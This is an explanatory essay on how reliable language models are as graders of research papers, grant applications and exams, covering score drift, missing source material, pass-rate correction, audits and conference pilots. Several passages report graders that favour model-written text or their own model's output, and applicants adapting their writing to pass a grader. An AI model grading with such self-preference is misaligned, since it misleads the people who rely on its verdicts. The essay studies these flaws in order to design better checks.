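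Dellarocas argues from company examples and doesn't measure how often this happens or whether employees improve less as a result. The argument is plausible because tailored cover letters lost value on Freelancer.com in much the same way. One important difference between reviews and job applications is that the manager and employee can talk. Boston Consulting Group's AI assistant reportedly cuts the time needed to write a review by 40%. If managers spend the time saved discussing the year's work with their employees, feedback could improve even if the written review becomes less informative.

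Dellarocas would rather have AI find evidence than write prose. A manager could ask it to find times when an employee changed the direction of a project, then read the original memo or meeting notes. The employee would choose which examples to include, and private messages would be off limits. This would give the employee something specific to learn from, such as a decision that went wrong and the reasoning behind it. The approach works best for people whose work leaves a written record. Someone who spends an hour helping a colleague in person may leave no document, so the manager would still have to ask about it.

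## What does a model's assessment still tell us?

An assessment usually contains comments and a verdict, such as a score or a pass. A comment can be useful even if nobody trusts the reviewer. If a reviewer points out that the gain is 12% in a paper's abstract but 8% in its results table, the author can check both in a minute. The author can't check a score of 6 out of 10 this way, so its value depends on how well the grader has scored similar work before.

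### Comments on papers

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI comments with unusually good human ones. The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026, all from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high.

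Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the human reviewers' guidelines, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer, listed the topics that mattered for each paper before seeing the human or AI reviews, so that neither could influence the criteria. It then compared the reviews.

The AI reviews beat the human reviews on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims roughly a third as often.

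A model grader may favor a text just because its prose is model-written, as Laurito and colleagues found with product descriptions. King and Worthington therefore ran a test with the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style, and they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They also had former editors of major journals judge a sample of the pairs blind, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too. The editors' judgement is the most convincing part of the study because it isn't subject to a model's bias.

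King and Worthington did not measure whether the papers improved after revision, or what would happen to a field if all its journals switched to AI reviewers. The first gap matters because better comments don't always lead to the hoped-for result, as the economics course showed. The guidelines also called for comprehensive, helpful reviews that did not focus on whether a paper was good enough for a particular journal. The study therefore provides good evidence about comments but little about accept-or-reject decisions.

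Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. In a study by the developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, a reviewing tool, expert scientists judged reviews comment by comment. GPT-5.2's review as a whole matched or beat the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers, so it was about as good as a paper's best human reviewer.

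In the largest deployment so far, a pilot described by Biswas and colleagues, the AAAI-26 conference kept its human reviewers and added one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers.

Newer models also find more to criticise. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor Opus 5.5 review the same conference papers. After a rewrite that merged repeated points, the older version's reviews listed a median of 12 weaknesses and the newer version's listed 27. GPT-6.1 Sol then compared the weaknesses with the text of 30 papers:

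| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses per review (median) | 12 | 27 |
| Supported by the paper's text | 87% | 83% |
| Contradicted by the paper's text | 8% | 5% |

A typical Opus 5.5 review would therefore contain about 22 criticisms that the text supports and one or two that it contradicts. A model checked the criticisms, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. A criticism can also be correct but trivial, so an author who receives 27 criticisms still has to decide which ones matter.

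Models and people tend to notice different things. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to unclear writing than the human reviewers did, by up to 20 percentage points, and several devoted a larger share to whether others could reproduce the work. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) found that models more often asked for missing comparisons with earlier methods, while people more often raised how much computation a method needs. These differences are a reason to add an AI review to the human ones rather than replace them.

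### Same faults, different scores

Guo describes four models that reviewed a prize-winning paper and all found the same discrepancy between its abstract and a later section. They disagreed about how much it mattered, giving the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on a scale from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance).

Even successive versions of one product can disagree this much. Guo had old and new versions score randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2027 while the conference was still reviewing them, so no model could have learned the decisions in training.

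| Older and newer grader | Papers | Rated 3 or 4 by the older | Rated 3 or 4 by the newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% |

No paper moved from the reject side to the accept side. For comparison, human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of the conference's initial reviews. A conference that had chosen its threshold using Opus 4.6 would have had to choose it again when the model changed seven months later.

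Telling the graders that about 30% of submissions are accepted did not help. In a smaller test, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of papers with this information and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A likely reason is that the grader sees one paper at a time and cannot tell which papers are in the top 30%.

To find the source of the change, Guo removed the scores from the reviews and had each version rate both its own comments and the other version's. Replacing the older version's comments with the newer version's lowered the share of accepted papers by 35 percentage points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. Much of the drop in scores seems to come from what the newer models write about a paper, so a low score may mean either that the paper is weak or that the grader looked harder.

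The order of the papers changed less than the scores did. Guo also asked each version to estimate where a paper ranked among all submissions, and the two Opus versions' estimates correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers. When each version selected its top 30%, the two agreed on whether to include 46 or 47 of 56 papers, compared with about 32 expected by chance.

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) makes a related distinction between matching the average human score, matching the score of each paper and putting papers in a similar order. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. Guo reports that adding guidance for area chairs to the prompt cut the study's average gap between model and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the correlation between the rankings barely rose, from 0.377 to 0.387.

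A model's ranking may be about as useful as another human reviewer's. For each of 99 papers, Guo set aside one human review and compared its score with the average of the other two. The single human's scores correlated with that average at 0.23, and Opus 5.5's rankings correlated with it at 0.44. These estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be close to zero, but the model is unlikely to be much worse than another human reviewer.

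Models' scores are less useful for picking out the best work. Guo's 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, and two GPT models put award-winning papers on the reject side in 34 of 40 reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but their scores did not separate the papers chosen for talks from the other accepted papers. Human scores did, but they had influenced the decisions, as in the earlier ICLR comparisons.

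Another weakness of tests on past decisions is that a model may remember the paper. When Opus 4.6 reviewed papers from ICLR 2026, it marked 11 as familiar and accepted all of them, although Guo would have expected about five acceptances. Guo has therefore registered predictions for the ICLR 2027 decisions, which are due on 16 December 2026.

### Does the grader repeat its score?

A model can also give the same work a different score when it grades it again, and a model that repeats its scores can still be wrong every time. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) separates consistency, which means giving the same score again in a new session, from agreement, which means giving scores similar to an expert's.

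Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested consistency by having models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for a little over 30%.

Voss's view that this is a failure at a reviewer's most basic task seems too harsh. Requiring ten identical scores is a strict test. If all papers were equally easy to score, a grader that gave its usual score 94% of the time would give ten identical scores to only about 54% of papers. Depending on the model, all ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers. Two human reviewers of the same paper often differ by more than that. The variation is still a problem for papers near a threshold, where one point decides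 the outcome.

Consistency depends heavily on the task. The grader in *ListQA* (2026) marked lists of facts. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two graders judged papers by AI agents on open research problems. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers 435 students' exams, which the model marked out of 40 using yes-or-no criteria.

| What the model graded | Grader | Runs | Same result in every run |
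|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of facts | GPT-OSS-120B | 5 | 86% to 90% |
| Papers by AI agents | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 86.5% |
| Papers by AI agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 57.7% |
| Conference papers | GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 56.5% |
| Exams marked out of 40 | A model that reads images | 4 | 49.0% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because more runs and longer scales both give a score more chances to change. The exam result is better than it looks, since two runs differed by at most one mark in 77% of comparisons.

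High consistency can also be a bad sign. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra was perfectly consistent on some of the later decisions, partly because it passed no papers. Opus 5.5 was slightly more consistent than Astra on individual criteria but less consistent on the overall grade. A paper had to meet every criterion to pass, so a changed judgment on one decisive criterion was enough to reverse the overall grade.

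Assessors can reduce this kind of variation by averaging several runs. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, rated papers based on their abstracts. Averaging five runs raised the correlation with the study's measure of quality from 0.40 to 0.48, and adding the second run produced most of the gain.

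### Choosing between research ideas

Funders have to judge research ideas before anyone has carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten AI safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a highly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. The models had to pick the one that researcher had scored higher.

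The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Self-preference can't explain the low scores, because the same model wrote both proposals in every pair. Baig and colleagues identify two other causes. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question behind them, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. On the other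 74 pairs, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. Part of the weakness may therefore be fairly easy to fix.

The human figure of 77% applies to clear cases that remained after discussion and selection. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question, which is close to chance. The models also judged the proposals without any discussion. An ordinary panel choosing between two decent proposals would probably do worse than 77%. The result shows that models are poor substitutes for experts on the pairs where experts can agree.

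### What the grader needs to see

Some faults are visible in the work itself, but others come to light only when the grader has something to compare it with. For a grant application, the difference looks like this:

| Fault | What the grader needs |
|---|---|
| The budget doesn't add up | The application |
| The summary promises more than the plan delivers | The application |
| The application misreports an earlier study | The earlier study |
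| The project breaks a rule of the funding call | The rules |
| The pilot experiment never took place | The data, or someone who was there |

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much the missing material matters. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to answer. When the grader was given only this reply, it found nothing wrong in three attempts, since the reply looked sensibly cautious. When it was also given the passages, it identified one with a price range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

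The researchers, who work at the company Hosho, then ran the comparison on a large set of labelled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims that the grader flags and the share of sound claims that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. Three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The cheapest grader did far better with the source than the most expensive did without it, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much.

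A grader can find nearly as many errors without the full source. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as with all of it. Adding a correct example answer can make grading less precise. On news summaries, giving the grader the article increased its precision, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Many different summaries of an article are acceptable, so the grader probably treated harmless differences from the reference as errors. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped, as Zheng and colleagues had found in mathematics.

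Feedback from a poorly informed grader can make work worse. In one test, a system's first drafts met 84% of the requirements they were given. After the system revised them using comments from a grader that had not seen the task, the share fell to 70%. Comments from a grader that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm. When the system was told to revise without any comments, its drafts met 87% of the requirements, and when it was given an exact list of the ones it had missed, they met 90%. An applicant who asks a chatbot to improve a proposal without giving it the funder's rules may run the same risk.

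Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. Their measurements are therefore more useful than their general theory. Uninformed feedback also caused harm on question answering, but the loss on arithmetic was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What users notice

The person who uses the work often has information that neither the writer nor the grader has. A programmer runs the code and sees it fail, and a customer knows which product they asked about. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much this information adds.

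The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model plant errors in them. One kind of error removed a crucial detail. For example, a database command meant to delete only inactive accounts would lose that condition and delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without simulated user feedback. The researchers also ran the test on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained.

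| Share of problems fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3 8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. For planted errors, it preferred the corrected answer in 80.9% of Qwen's cases but only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. A capable grader also seems prone to missing the errors that a capable writer misses without help.

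On real complaints, the grader preferred the corrected answer in only 34% to 54% of cases. These figures are much less certain. A model decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and its decisions agreed well with human checks for planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly for real complaints (0.24), so some of the grader's apparent mistakes on real conversations may have been correct choices.

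In a further test, one model graded another's answers. Gemini 3 Flash compared Qwen's revisions and picked the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Harder errors could explain some of this drop, but either way, an assessor who relies on a model's verdict will tend to undervalue improvements that required outside information.

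### Correcting a pass rate

An assessor can still learn a good deal from an unreliable grader by measuring how often it is wrong. This requires trusted labels, which are judgements from a more reliable source, such as experts, on a sample of the same work. The sample gives estimates of the grader's true-pass and false-pass rates. The overall pass rate then follows from a simple sum:

Observed pass rate = true-pass rate × good share + false-pass rate × bad share

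Since the good and bad shares add up to 100%, the assessor can rearrange this to find the share of good work:

Good share = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

Suppose a grader passes 95% of good applications and 30% of bad ones, and 82% of all applications pass. The share of applications that are good is then (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 80%. Applicants then learn to write for the grader, and it starts passing 60% of bad applications. If the overall pass rate is still 82%, the share that are good is now (0.82 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 63%.

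| | Before applicants adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| True-pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| False-pass rate | 30% | 60% |
| Observed pass rate | 82% | 82% |
| Share of applications that are good | 80% | 63% |
| Share of passes that are deserved | 93% | 73% |

An assessor can't tell from the pass rate alone that anything has changed. If they kept using the old error rates, they would still report that 80% of the applications were good.

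For this reason, the labels have to match the work being assessed. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) assume in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that the labelled and unlabelled samples come from the same writer model. Error rates that an assessor measured on applications written by people, or by last year's model, may be wrong for applications written by this year's model. Guo's results suggest that the assessor also needs new labels whenever the grader's version changes.

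The correction becomes less precise as the grader gets worse. Suppose we estimate the false-pass rate from 50 bad applications. An estimate of 30% could easily be off by 13 percentage points, which puts the share of good applications between about 75% and 83%. An estimate of 60% with a similar margin puts it between about 38% and 73%. If only one application in five is bad, finding 50 bad ones requires labelling about 250.

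Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating the share of good applications and the grader's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the labelled sample. In their tests, this lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats the grader's confident and unconfident verdicts separately lowered it by up to about 30%. The correction still applies only to the group as a whole, so it can't identify which of the passed applications are bad.

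In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it assesses, no method of correcting the grader's bias can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The reduction in their experiments was even smaller.

A short calculation shows why. When unlabelled work is plentiful, a grader reduces the number of labels needed in proportion to how well its verdicts track the truth:

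Labels needed with the grader = labels needed without it × (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the correct ones. Suppose the writer's answers and the grader's verdicts are each right 80% of the time. At best, when all the grader's mistakes are rejections of good answers, ρ² is 0.375, and an assessor who would have needed 1,000 labels needs 625. The limit does not apply when the grader is more accurate than the writer, which is more likely if the grader has the source material or can run a test.

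Trusted labels take experts a long time to produce, and experts don't always agree on them. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts spent more than 4,000 hours grading six models' answers to 413 management problems. An expert needed about 50 minutes per answer. When two experts ranked the same answers, their rankings correlated at only 0.34, where 1 means the same order. The correlation rose to 0.43 when the rankings came from a checklist of specific requirements, so labels on specific points may be somewhat more reliable than overall impressions.

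## How can a review be redesigned to serve its purpose?

Expert labels take a lot of time, so it makes sense to settle as much of a review as possible with outside checks and save people's time for the remaining questions. The right check depends on the purpose of the review.

### A check for each purpose

| Purpose | Outside check | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring whether code or mathematics is correct | Tests, or a formal proof that a computer verifies | Writing the tests, or stating the claim in a formal language | The tests may miss what users need, and the proof may be of the wrong statement |
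| Measuring whether factual claims are true | The cited sources or original data | Finding and reading them | A source can be wrong |
| Selecting people for their ability | Live work or an oral examination | Examiners' time | Nerves and fluency affect the result |
| Selecting projects | Later outcomes | Years of waiting | Nobody sees how the rejected projects would have done |
| Helping the author improve | A second attempt without help | Another task to set and mark | One attempt is a rough measure, and the new task may be easier or harder |
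| Rewarding effort | A record of the process, such as dated drafts or laboratory logs | Keeping and reading the record, and some loss of privacy | A model can invent a convincing record |

Making someone answerable isn't in the table because no check can do it.

A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but not whether the proven statement is the one people wanted. Suppose a model writes a function to sort a list of customers by age and proves that the output is always in order. A function that always returned an empty list would meet this specification, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same customers as the input. A person still has to read the specification, though it is usually much shorter than the proof.

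Tests have a similar gap because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A model that writes both the program and the tests may overlook the same case in both. Asking the customer for a few real examples is an easy precaution.

Later outcomes are the most relevant evidence for a funder and the hardest to use. The award can cause later success, as the Dutch study of applicants with nearly identical review scores suggests. A funder also never learns what the rejected projects would have achieved. It could use a small part of its budget to fund a random sample of the projects that narrowly missed, which would show whether scores near the funding line predict later outcomes.

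If a review is meant to help students learn, the right check is a later test, which the economics course described earlier used. The improved essays alone would have been misleading about how much the students learned.

### Oral examinations, work samples and process records

A conversation about an essay can still show what the student can do, which the essay alone no longer does reliably. The examiner picks two or three decisions in the text, asks the student to explain them, and then changes an assumption. With the essay on taxing farmers' water use, the examiner might ask who bears the tax if farmers can switch to a crop that needs less water. A student who has memorised a model's explanation will probably manage the questions about the text but struggle with the new case. If the student can handle both, they have learned the material, even if a model wrote the essay.

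Examining each of the 138 students on the Zurich course for fifteen minutes would take about 35 hours, half the time their teachers would need to write comments on one assignment. The university could instead examine a random fifth of the students for each assignment, in about seven hours. A student who handed in a model's essays for five assignments would then have about a two in three chance of being examined at least once.

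Oral examinations can also be unfair to nervous students and those working in a second language, who may understand more than they can say under pressure. Preparation time helps, and so does a second examiner who marks a recording without knowing the first mark.

A voice model could ask the questions cheaply enough to examine everyone. But if a model also gives the mark, the university again depends on a model grader, and fluent speech could mislead it just as fluent prose can. A safer design would have the model conduct the interview and teachers mark the recordings, or at least a random sample. Candidates would also need to take the examination in a supervised room, because at home a second model could supply the answers. Before relying on such an examination, the university should have teachers examine some of the same students and compare the marks.

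Employers can ask for a work sample, such as an hour spent repairing a faulty program. If the job involves working with models, applicants should have one during the test, and the task should depend on what the person adds, such as noticing that the model's repair breaks something else. An employer with 100 applicants can't supervise 100 hours of tests, so it still needs a shortlist. If cover letters are no longer informative, it could pick the shortlist at random from the applicants who meet the basic requirements.

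Process records are most useful when someone other than the author keeps them. A laboratory instrument's log of each measurement is good evidence that an experiment took place. Drafts from the applicant's own computer are much weaker evidence, since a model can write ten plausible drafts almost as easily as one.

### From the decision to the checks

The design of a review should start with the decision it informs. Suppose a funder receives 400 applications for medical trials and can pay for 40. It might want a model to pick out applications the panel needn't read, to rank the rest, or to advise applicants. Which errors are acceptable depends on the use. If the model is there to reduce the panel's reading, it should pass anything doubtful, because the panel spends only an hour or so on an application passed by mistake but never sees one rejected by mistake.

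Next, the funder lists the application's claims that somebody could check. One application might say that an earlier study found a 12% improvement, that 40 patients per group are enough, that a hospital has agreed to take part, and that the question is important. A model can check the 12% by reading the study. It can check the number of patients by running the standard calculation instead of recalling a rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs about 64 patients per group, so 40 is too few. Somebody can email the hospital to confirm that it agreed. The panel has to judge whether the question is important.

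The grader then needs the means to make these checks, and the system should force it to use them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers by planting errors in recent papers. On astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors with detailed instructions alone, and 91% when it could also run code. Access to sources helped less when the model could decide whether to read them. Claude, which had that choice, found 27% of the citation errors, while the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which always retrieves the cited papers, found 47%.

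Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. It had no advantage on machine learning papers, apparently because the models already knew that literature. So a funder will probably gain most from enforced source checks in fields that models know less well.

An application that fails a reliable check should not be approved just because a model judged it favourably. Wahi also applied this rule to changes in agents' instructions. Extra tools help less with matters of taste. In a study by You and colleagues, graders that gather their own evidence gave uneven gains in predicting which answer people prefer.

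A review should keep comments separate from scores, because scores can influence a decision without anyone having checked them. In Verma (2026), *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, although the conference had accepted under a quarter of its submissions. The 137 papers may have been better than average, but accepting nearly all of them would still not help a conference choose among them.

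ICML 2026 separated feedback from evaluation by offering authors AI comments before the submission deadline. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that Google's tool commented on about 4,500 papers, and that reviewers and chairs never saw the comments. In 869 survey responses, 73% rated the comments very or mostly helpful. Among respondents whose papers had experiments, 31% said the comments led them to run new ones. Google researchers built the tool and helped write the report, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. Still, a new experiment changes the research itself, unlike the reworded abstracts that raised AI scores in the earlier study.

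Graders should also record their judgements before they see anyone else's. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 conference submissions. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. Even combined, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised.

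In a further test, nine models made the final decision. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison favours human reviews, because the conference had used them to decide. Still, it suggests that models relying on AI reviews can unanimously reach a decision that people with other evidence would reject.

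The last step is to name a person who is accountable for the decision. At NeurIPS this is largely the area chair, whose judgement mostly determines the programme, according to NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle*. Turner (2026) accepts in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that AI reviews can help improve papers, but argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor.

Putting an official's name on a decision achieves little if the official has no time to disagree with it. An official who has to confirm 200 rejections in a four-hour afternoon has just over a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. At ten minutes each, the same work takes about 33 hours, which the funder has to pay for. The official also needs the authority to overturn the grader's decisions, and should write the main reason for each rejection in their own words.

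### Testing a grader before use

To test for favouritism, an assessor can have every candidate grader score work from every likely writer, including people who did not use a model. Experts score the same work without knowing who wrote it. Here is an invented example with average scores out of 10:

| Who wrote the applications | Grader A | Grader B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
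| Model B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| People | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.5 |

Both graders give Model B's applications half a point more than people's, although the experts rate the two equally. This looks like a general preference for model-written text. Grader A adds another full point for applications by its own model, which looks like self-preference. Without the experts' ratings, the funder couldn't rule out that Model A writes better applications and Grader B scores them too low.

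The same grid can show false-pass rates. If each model passes more of its own faulty applications than the other grader does on the same items, the writer and grader probably share errors. The faults must be ones the writers made themselves, not planted ones.

Planted errors are better for measuring how many mistakes a grader finds. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on altered versions of 257 AI conference papers. A model mapped how the statements in each paper supported one another. The researchers then contradicted one statement at a time, at varying distances from the main claims, to produce 1,164 faulty versions. A contradiction counted as found if any of four reviews mentioned it. The researchers' own system found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system, though part of the lead came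 from using a different underlying model. All the systems tended to find fewer of the contradictions further from the main claims.

The system did much worse on real mistakes. When it reviewed papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, it raised a similar concern in 26% of cases and matched the stated error in 16%. Planted contradictions may be easier to spot, since human raters judged that about a third of the contradictions in a small sample did not fit the surrounding sentences. The withdrawn papers also came mostly from mathematics and physics, and some withdrawal notes were too vague to match. Even so, a funder should expect a grader to find fewer real errors than planted ones.

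The test also needs clean copies to count false alarms, because a grader that objected to every sentence would find every planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues included them, and most of their reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37% but hardly changed GPT-5.5's. Two small open models built for reviewing found less than 3%, so a model can evidently write something that looks like a review without being able to find mistakes.

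Missing information is especially hard to detect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and some by deleting it. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. From one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A simple remedy would be a form on which every author states whether they reported all measures and exclusions, because a missing answer would leave a visible blank.

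The rise from 71 to 93 also shows that combining comments can work better than combining votes. A majority vote gains little from a mixed panel whose members make similar mistakes, but when comments are combined, only one reviewer needs to point out an error for somebody to verify it. The drawback is that somebody has to read all the comments. The best system alone made 512 on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong.

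Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, and models found nearly all of them. Public test sets also lose value once models or their developers have seen them. A funder would do better to plant new errors in its own past applications and keep them private.

Another useful test is to rewrite work without changing its substance and see whether the score changes. A person has to confirm that the content is the same, because some of the rewrites by Baumann and colleagues contained invented results. The funder should also grade the original twice to learn how much the score varies when the text stays the same.

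The funder can learn just as much from the opposite change, which is to leave the prose alone and remove something essential, such as the trial's control group. If better prose raises the average score by 0.5 points and removing the control group lowers it by only 0.2, the grader gives more weight to the quality of the prose than to a basic part of the design.

### A random audit

A grader that did well before launch can get worse while its pass rate stays the same, like the one in the earlier example that kept passing 82% of applications. The funder believes, based on the original test, that 7% of that grader's passes are bad. The funder now draws 100 passed applications at random, and experts find that 27 are bad.

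The 95% interval for the true share is approximately:

0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 100) = 0.27 ± 0.087

So between about 18% and 36% of the passes are bad, which rules out the funder's belief that the share is still 7%. At 7%, the experts would have found about seven bad applications, and almost certainly not 27. Among 1,000 passes, the funder should expect about 270 bad ones instead of the 70 it had assumed.

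The experts could be wrong too. If only 7 of the 100 applications were bad, the experts would have had to wrongly mark 20 of the 93 good ones as bad to reach 27. That is hard to believe if they were checking for a definite fault, such as a budget that doesn't add up, but quite possible if they were judging overall promise, given how weakly grant reviewers' scores agree. An audit should therefore check mainly for specific faults.

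The experts also shouldn't know how the grader decided, since they may be inclined to agree with it. Mixing in some rejected applications hides the grader's decisions from them and shows how much good work it rejects. The selection has to be random rather than based on complaints, because applicants rarely complain about an undeserved pass.

Business experts in *EuroExec* needed 50 minutes per answer. At that rate, checking 100 applications would take about 83 hours. A funder that reviews applications all year could check 20 passed applications a month. It would find five or more bad ones in about 1% of months if 7% of passed applications were bad, and in about two months out of three if the share had risen to 27%. Detecting a small change takes far more checking, and reliably telling 10% from 7% takes more than 600 applications.

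After a result like 27 in 100, the funder should stop treating a pass as final until it knows what the bad applications have in common. If many of them misreport earlier studies, for example, it can add a source check. It also needs new estimates of the grader's error rates before it corrects any more pass rates.

### What conferences have tried

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled trial, run at ICLR 2025, in which humans still wrote the reviews and a model commented on them. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, a system based on Claude could post suggestions, hidden from authors and other reviewers. It suggested adding detail to vague criticisms, pointed to passages that already answered a reviewer's question, and flagged unprofessional remarks. The system was not given the reviewer's scores and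 was instructed not to add new criticisms.

One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. The system pointed out that the paper already seemed to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3.

Reviewers revised 27% of the nearly 19,000 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9% in a randomly chosen control group, so the suggestions seem to have prompted about 17 extra revisions per 100 reviews. Two AI researchers compared original and revised versions without knowing which was newer, and preferred the revised one in 89% of 100 cases. Those cases came from reviewers who had adopted most of their suggestions, so the typical improvement was probably smaller.

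The tool was meant to improve comments, so it is reassuring that the trial found no significant effect on average scores or acceptance rates. It also cost only about 50 cents a review. The researchers did not test whether the revised reviews led to better papers.

AAAI-26 went further with its official AI reviews. Verma reports that about one in seven of the committee members and chairs who responded to the conference's survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and more than half said it had not. About half thought the AI reviews found problems that people would have missed. But Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

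ICML 2026 tried to respect both sides of the debate over using LLMs in peer review. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies. One banned LLMs altogether. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban, but any who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it. Under both policies, reviewers were responsible for everything in their reviews.

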